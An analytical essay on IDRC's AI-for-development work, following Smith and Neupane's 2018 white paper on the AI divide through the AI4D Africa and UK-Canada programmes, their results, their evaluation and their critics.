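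The warning is also hard to test, because it applies only if nobody acts. In 2018, Smith and Neupane already pointed to signs of action, including European data law and France's plan to ban fake news. If unrest never comes, it will be hard to know whether they were wrong or such measures worked.

Others have since reached similar conclusions about inequality. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports that a UN panel warned in July 2026 that AI's rapid, uneven spread may make inequality worse. The World Bank is more hopeful. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports that the bank thinks AI could narrow the gaps if countries have electricity, internet access, skills and strong institutions, but could widen them otherwise. The panel and the bank disagree largely about whether poorer countries can build these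 foundations in time.

### Fifteen recommendations and a global fund

Smith and Neupane make five recommendations for each of what they call the three layers of an AI ecosystem:

- **Policy and regulation:** Survey AI activity in the Global South every year or two, identify rules that governments with little capacity can enforce, track effects on employment, establish who is liable for harmful AI decisions, and study effects on human rights.
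- **Applications:** Support socially useful applications, find out which ones work and for whom, test them for bias before and after release, involve marginalised groups in their design, and learn how to extend successful ones to new places.
- **Infrastructure and skills:** Build AI expertise in government, support local research centres, find cheap ways to teach AI skills to women and marginalised groups, widen access to data and computing power, and study the benefits and risks of open AI.

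The 2018 white paper also proposes a global "AI for Development fund" to build up centres of excellence in the Global South. The centres would do research, advise governments, work with the communities that AI affects and collaborate with researchers elsewhere. The proposal follows from the paper's definition of the AI divide, since people who can design AI locally depend less on choices made abroad.

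The proposal does not specify a budget, donors or who would control the money. A centre in a capital city might mainly benefit people who are already well educated, and so widen the AI divide within a country while narrowing it between countries. Smith and Neupane partly address this by asking the centres to involve marginalised communities, but they do not say how a funder would check that they do.

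Smith and Neupane had found very little evidence on AI in poorer countries, so it was reasonable to conclude that more research was needed, although IDRC, as a research funder, had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But research takes years, and they wanted action before AI disrupted societies. Some of their fifteen proposals, such as testing for bias, could start at once, while others depended on studies that had not been done. They did not rank the proposals by urgency. IDRC took up several of them in later programmes.

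### From open development to open AI

The recommendation on "open AI" (unrelated to the company OpenAI) is the clearest link to Smith's earlier work. It calls for research on how best to share AI tools, algorithms and datasets, and on what would enable a wide range of people to reuse and adapt them, not just those who already have skills and resources. It also calls for researchers to weigh the benefits of sharing data against people's privacy.

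Smith and Seward drew the same distinction between supplying content and using it when they separated open distribution from open consumption in 2017. The distinction also mattered in Bangalore, where access to land records, on its own, helped those who already had power. A free AI model raises the same problem if only companies with powerful computers and trained engineers can adapt it.

Smith and Neupane do not cite the 2017 article or mention open development by name in their argument, so the article's influence on this recommendation is inferred from the shared author and similar ideas. The documented links are more limited. They thank Laurent Elder, Smith's co-author on the 2010 article, and Aaron Martin, who co-wrote a chapter of the MIT Press book. They also cite Marshall S. Smith's chapter of that book, on open teaching materials, and several publications on digital learning from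 FIT-ED, a Philippine foundation that Matthew Smith had dealt with for IDRC.

The white paper recommends making AI research, tools and training data free "as much as possible". This goes further than the 2011 editorial, in which Smith and colleagues declined to favour open policies in advance. The white paper's next recommendation is for research into whether such openness does more good than harm.

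Smith and Neupane referred readers to a 2017 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, for the benefits and risks of openness. Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. He warned that in the long term, sharing source code and scientific results could intensify a race to build advanced AI, leaving developers less room to slow down for safety. Smith and Neupane asked only for research on the short and medium term, which left out Bostrom's most serious concern.

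## Responsible AI and the AI4D programmes

IDRC acted on the white paper within two years. In his essay on the paper, Smith announced that IDRC would launch a "network of excellence" in sub-Saharan Africa and was talking to other funders about an "AI for development" initiative. In 2020 IDRC and Sida, Sweden's development agency, launched Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D Africa), a five-year programme worth 20 million Canadian dollars (CAD).

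Its purpose was to support responsible AI. IDRC's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Development* defines this as designing, developing and deploying AI systems that are "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". An older page, *Combating inequality with responsible artificial intelligence*, has "ethical" in place of "safe" and "rights-based". Both definitions list aims without ranking them. A chatbot about HIV, for example, should be easy for teenagers to use and must protect what they tell it, but a developer may have to sacrifice some of one for the other.

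### How the money reached projects

IDRC's *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023), a call for bids to evaluate the programme, describes three kinds of work. IDRC funded policy research through two centres in English-speaking Africa, a network in French-speaking Africa, and an observatory to represent African views in global debates. It funded innovation through five networks, covering farming, climate, education, gender, and reproductive and maternal health. It funded training through three laboratories at public universities and through scholarships aimed at women and speakers of minority languages.

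IDRC worked with most innovators through innovation networks. An African institution served as the hub of each network, mentoring the teams and passing on smaller grants. By February 2023 the programme consisted of sixteen grants, according to IDRC's *Questions and Answers* (2023) for bidders. The hubs allowed this small number of grants to support many projects. IDRC now credits the programme with nearly 100 innovations, though the term can cover anything from a student's experimental model to a service with thousands of users.

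One of the larger grants went to the Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. IDRC funded the lab in the first phase, and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) has since joined as a funder. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review, reports that RAIL created three datasets in a year: photographs of diseased crops, measurements from a farm that grows crops under solar panels, and recordings of English spoken in different parts of Ghana.

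Every speaker read the same three scripts, so differences between the recordings reflect accent rather than word choice. A developer could use the recordings to build software that handles Ghanaian speech better. People downloaded RAIL's datasets 513 times. Download counts are a better measure than availability, which Smith and Seward criticised in 2017 as a test of open data, but they do not show that anyone built something useful.

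RAIL also received €1.03 million from the French embassy, and its principal investigator contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy. Seventeen researchers there were working on devices for people with disabilities, including an AI-enabled wheelchair. Kuria (2026) reports in *AI4D at AI for Good and Geneva AI Week 2026* that a team from the university presented two peer-reviewed papers in Geneva in July 2026. The grant therefore helped to produce data, train researchers and influence policy. FCDO does not report that any of the devices had reached their intended users.

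### Smith's role

Smith's OECD profile describes him as the manager of AI4D Africa, while IDRC's staff page for Naser Faruqui, its director of Education and Science, says that Faruqui oversees AI4D Africa and several other programmes. Both can be true if Smith ran the programme and reported to Faruqui, but neither page says whether he did.

Other IDRC staff share the work. According to the *Steering Committee* page of Lacuna Fund, which pays for AI training data, Gillian Dowie, another senior program specialist at IDRC, oversees research on AI for development and on feminist AI. Public accounts of AI4D Africa do not record which grants Smith proposed or approved, so the programme's results cannot be credited to him personally.

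It is also unclear who runs the larger programme that followed. Two senior officials, one from FCDO and one from IDRC, govern it as an executive committee, but FCDO's review does not name them. Faruqui has written about the programme as the director responsible for it, but IDRC does not name a day-to-day head. Smith's profile mentions only the African programme and does not show that he manages its successor.

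### Growth since 2023

Britain and Canada announced the larger programme at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to AI4D's timeline, it started with £38 million, and in 2024 the two governments announced another £20 million to extend it to the Indo-Pacific. By April 2025 the budget was £63.6 million, of which Britain was paying £53 million. The programme runs until March 2029.

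In its 2025 review, FCDO counted 12 university labs in 11 African countries, although it described those in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established". By 2026 there were 13, according to Faruqui's *Three ways Canada can contribute to the global development of artificial intelligence*. Expansion in Asia began in February 2026 with a three-year policy and innovation network. Four organisations, including LIRNEasia, run the network, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*.

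IDRC and FCDO also coordinate with other donors. Faruqui reports that this group has aligned more than CAD 200 million of spending on AI for development. Its funding for joint projects includes US$18 million for work on more than 40 African languages and US$10 million to give researchers access to computing power.

AI4D's dependence on British funding is a risk. In September 2026 ICTworks, a website about technology in aid, noted that FCDO had allocated only £70 million to its global technology directorate for the three years to March 2029. If AI4D's British funding comes from that allocation, it will take up a large part of the total.

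### Evidence of results

FCDO gave the programme's first year a score of A+, meaning that it had done better than planned. These are some of the figures behind the score, for April 2024 to March 2025:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Times policymakers took part in research | 20 | 66 |
| New policies or regulations that drew on AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 |
| Labs and networks | 25 | 28 |
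| Graduate students supported | 10 | 19 |
| New or updated datasets | 3 | 6 |
| Health innovations | 47 | 57 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | None set | 2 |
| People reached by innovations | 1,100 | 1,100 |

FCDO's own programme lead and programme manager led the review. They conceded that some targets had been too low, so exceeding them proves little. Most of the measures are counts of activities, which is reasonable for a year spent mainly on setting up projects. Only the last row is a count of users, all of whom came from projects that began in the first phase.

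One first-phase project was BESHTE, a chatbot from the University of Embu in Kenya that encourages young people to get tested for HIV. It answers in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Kenyan slang. About 500 students used it, but FCDO does not say how many then took a test.

The best evidence of wide use comes from a Kenyan service for pregnant women and new mothers. Faruqui writes that it reaches millions of mothers through basic mobile phones and has significantly improved how often they seek care. The service appears to be PROMPTS, which the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs, using AI to sort mothers' messages by urgency. It had several other backers, including the Gates Foundation, so only part of the credit belongs to AI4D. Faruqui admits that such examples "remain limited".

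IDRC planned an independent evaluation of AI4D Africa for 2023. It capped bids at CAD 110,000, about half a per cent of the programme's budget, and asked for documents, new data and a range of viewpoints. Several of the main evaluation questions were about how well the programme was "positioned" to build skills or influence policy, which is easier to show than whether it affected people's lives.

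According to FCDO, IDRC commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics to evaluate the first phase in early 2024. This was either the planned evaluation, starting late, or a different one. By then the two governments had announced the larger programme, so the findings could influence its design but not the decision to expand. FCDO reports that the evaluators praised IDRC as an early investor in African AI and recommended closer links between researchers, businesses and governments. Its summary includes no figures for the programme's effects.

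FCDO and IDRC plan to judge their influence on policy by how many countries in Africa and Asia improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index compares what governments do to promote responsible AI. In 2022, IDRC and Canada's foreign ministry began a CAD 3 million project to develop it. The first edition, in 2024, covered 138 countries, and the second, in July 2026, covered 135.

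A better score on the index would be weak evidence that AI4D had worked. Governments were writing AI policies for many reasons, so an evaluator would need to compare countries where the programme was active with similar ones where it was not. The index also measures what governments do, not whether people are better off. IDRC helped to pay for the index and AI4D researchers help to run it, so it is not a fully independent measure of the programme.

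More direct tests may come from the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which the British government announced in Cape Town in late 2025. IDRC says it will fund research into which AI tools work and who benefits. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, will provide the methods.

### What IDRC took from the white paper

IDRC says that the white paper "provided the basis for much" of its AI research programming, and its call for bids says that it launched AI4D Africa in response to the paper's agenda. Several of the paper's proposals have close counterparts in what IDRC and its partners funded:

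| Proposal in 2018 | What followed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of excellence in the Global South | University labs and regional policy centres | Few; the design is similar |
| A global AI for Development fund | Two-donor programmes and a group of cooperating funders | No single fund |
| A survey of AI activity every year or two | The Global Index, in 2024 and 2026 | It covers government action, not AI activity as a whole |
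| Research on employment | A 2025 call for studies in Africa | It came seven years later |
| Tests of which applications work, and for whom | The evidence alliance of 2025 | It came after IDRC had funded many innovations |

IDRC's statements are good evidence that the paper shaped the programme as a whole, although a funder has reason to present its work as following a plan. The statements do not show that the paper led to any particular grant. Smith's essay suggests that IDRC was already planning a network and talking to donors soon after the paper came out, so the paper may partly have set out ideas that staff already shared.

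Smith and Neupane had wanted to know which applications worked before extending them to new places, but IDRC supported nearly 100 innovations first and joined a large effort to test such tools only later. In 2026 Faruqui was still calling for stronger evidence on "what works, for whom, and under what conditions", a question close to the one Smith had asked about online government in his thesis.

### Snake oil and imported principles

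In their 2022 encyclopedia entry, Smith and Seward name three constraints on AI in poorer countries. The first is governance, since many states cannot protect citizens' rights or lack even basic data protection laws. The second is infrastructure, including a shortage of labelled local data. The third is people. Several African countries have active groups of AI researchers, but these groups include too few women, and AI specialists work too little with experts in fields such as health. AI4D Africa's policy research and training addressed governance and people, but data became a separate area of work only in the larger programme with Britain.

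They are blunt about one kind of AI. Borrowing a term from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, they describe programs that help decide who gets parole, a loan or a job interview as "AI snake oil". They object on three grounds:

- The programs learn from records that reflect past discrimination.
- They predict human behaviour, which AI had not yet done accurately enough.
- A mistake can do serious harm to someone's life.

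Loan-approval software shows how these problems combine. If a bank has seldom lent to women, its records contain few women who repaid, and software trained on those records may keep refusing women who would have repaid. The bank then never collects the evidence that would correct the software. Smith and Seward add that many problems do not need AI.

Their standard also applies to projects that IDRC funds. A student in AI4D's reproductive health network built a model to predict miscarriages among women in Uganda from medical and social data. Medical predictions may be more reliable than predictions of behaviour, but a wrong one could still frighten a healthy woman or falsely reassure one at risk. FCDO presents the model as a demonstration of what AI can do, but does not say how accurate it was or whether any clinic had tested it.

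Smith and Seward also criticise the many published principles for ethical AI, most of which include transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They argue that people in the Global North wrote almost all of these principles, which may therefore not suit other places, and that the principles give developers no practical guidance.

The second criticism is stronger, because a principle's origin does not show that it is wrong. Suppose a clinic texts test results to patients in a village where families share a phone. Privacy matters there as much as anywhere, but advice that assumes everyone has their own phone will not protect it, so the clinic needs a different way to apply the same principle.

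AI4D has tried to fill this gap. A lab at the African Centre for Technology Studies in Kenya is mentoring 13 innovators in responsible AI. In 2025, FCDO still found gaps between the programme's principles and its practice.

### Who should slow down?

In *Ensuring generative AI is responsible AI*, an undated essay about systems such as ChatGPT, Smith argues that AI is advancing faster than researchers can study its effects, especially in the Global South, and that they need time to gather evidence. He probably wrote the essay in 2023, since he compares the latest version with "the 2022 model" and describes the programme with Sida as current.

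Much of the essay consists of comments from IDRC's partners. Jerry John Kponyo, of the university that hosts RAIL, expects generative AI to help with diagnosis and teaching in remote areas. Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird AI in Uganda thinks it could help create the African content that developers lack. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa worries that it will strengthen the political influence of the rich. Smith also lists disinformation and bias as risks and concludes that it is "crucial to proceed cautiously with AI development and deployment".

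Smith does not say who should proceed cautiously, for how long, or what evidence would be enough. He could mean that AI companies should delay new models, that governments should require tests before release, or that aid agencies should hold back from using AI in their projects. These are very different policies, and IDRC controls only part of the last one. He also does not weigh what would be lost by waiting, though Kponyo's and Mwebaze's hopes imply that something would be.

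His premise about speed is easier to defend. In August 2025 IDRC invited proposals to study AI's effects on African jobs and incomes. It planned to choose the winners in December and give them up to three years to finish, so some results may not appear until the end of 2028. Any AI product they study will probably have changed by then. Faster studies would narrow the gap, and so would safeguards that can start before the evidence is complete, such as a way for people to appeal against an automated decision.

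### Advanced AI

Smith has written little about whether AI itself could endanger humanity. In an endnote to the 2018 white paper, he and Neupane cited experts who saw no imminent threat to humankind, which leaves open whether AI could become a threat later.

In 2022 Smith and Seward described AI models as "narrow", meaning that each could do only the task it was trained for. They wrote that a chess program could not play the board game Go, and that the language model GPT-3 could play neither. They said general, humanlike intelligence was outside the scope of AI in development "at the time of writing", but they warned that parts of their entry might soon be "embarrassingly out of date".

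In 2026 Faruqui described AI agents that can set goals, plan, write code and carry out complex tasks with little human help. A single general-purpose system can now do work that once required many separate ones. This also makes it harder to test, because checking it on one task reveals less about what it may do on others.

The essay on generative AI does not discuss human extinction or loss of control over AI either. AI4D has since moved closer to such questions by funding a lab in Cape Town on AI safety, peace and security, but there is no evidence that Smith proposed it. His statements from 2018 and 2022 may not reflect his view of the systems of 2026.

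### Who sets the priorities

A more basic objection to this work is that a funder in the Global North is setting priorities for the Global South. Smith and Neupane admitted in another endnote to the white paper that they wrote from that standpoint. They answered that researchers in the Global South should lead the research.

IDRC's 2025 call for studies of jobs and incomes shows the limits of that answer. According to IDRC's *Information Session* (2025), only organisations registered in low- and middle-income countries in sub-Saharan Africa could lead a bid. But the funders had already chosen the themes, one of which was "AI colonialism", and IDRC staff sat on the committee that judged the bids. African researchers could decide how to study a question, but had less say over which questions received money. The executive committee that approves AI4D's budget and strategy has no African member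 organisation.

The funders' own interests also affect the programme. Faruqui recommends AI aid partly because it can serve Canada's foreign policy, trade and security. FCDO warns that new Canadian security rules on research partnerships may stop IDRC from funding some institutions in the Indo-Pacific, however good their work is.

Local leadership still has effects. When few women with disabilities applied for one set of scholarships, a grantee's feedback led to a redesign. Three AI4D partners are among the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which gives them influence well beyond IDRC. But they are established experts, and their places on the panel do not show that farmers or patients have more say.

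Local leadership within an AI programme also cannot settle whether the money should go to AI. MERL Tech Initiative's *Made in Africa* (2025), a report on using AI to evaluate projects in Africa, asks whether Africans should adopt these tools at all and calls for locally defined priorities. Smith and Seward acknowledge that spending on AI is hard to justify where people lack basic services, but reply that AI can extend scarce expertise to more people. That may be true in a district with one doctor and a reliable diagnostic tool, but AI4D cannot provide a second doctor if the community would prefer one.
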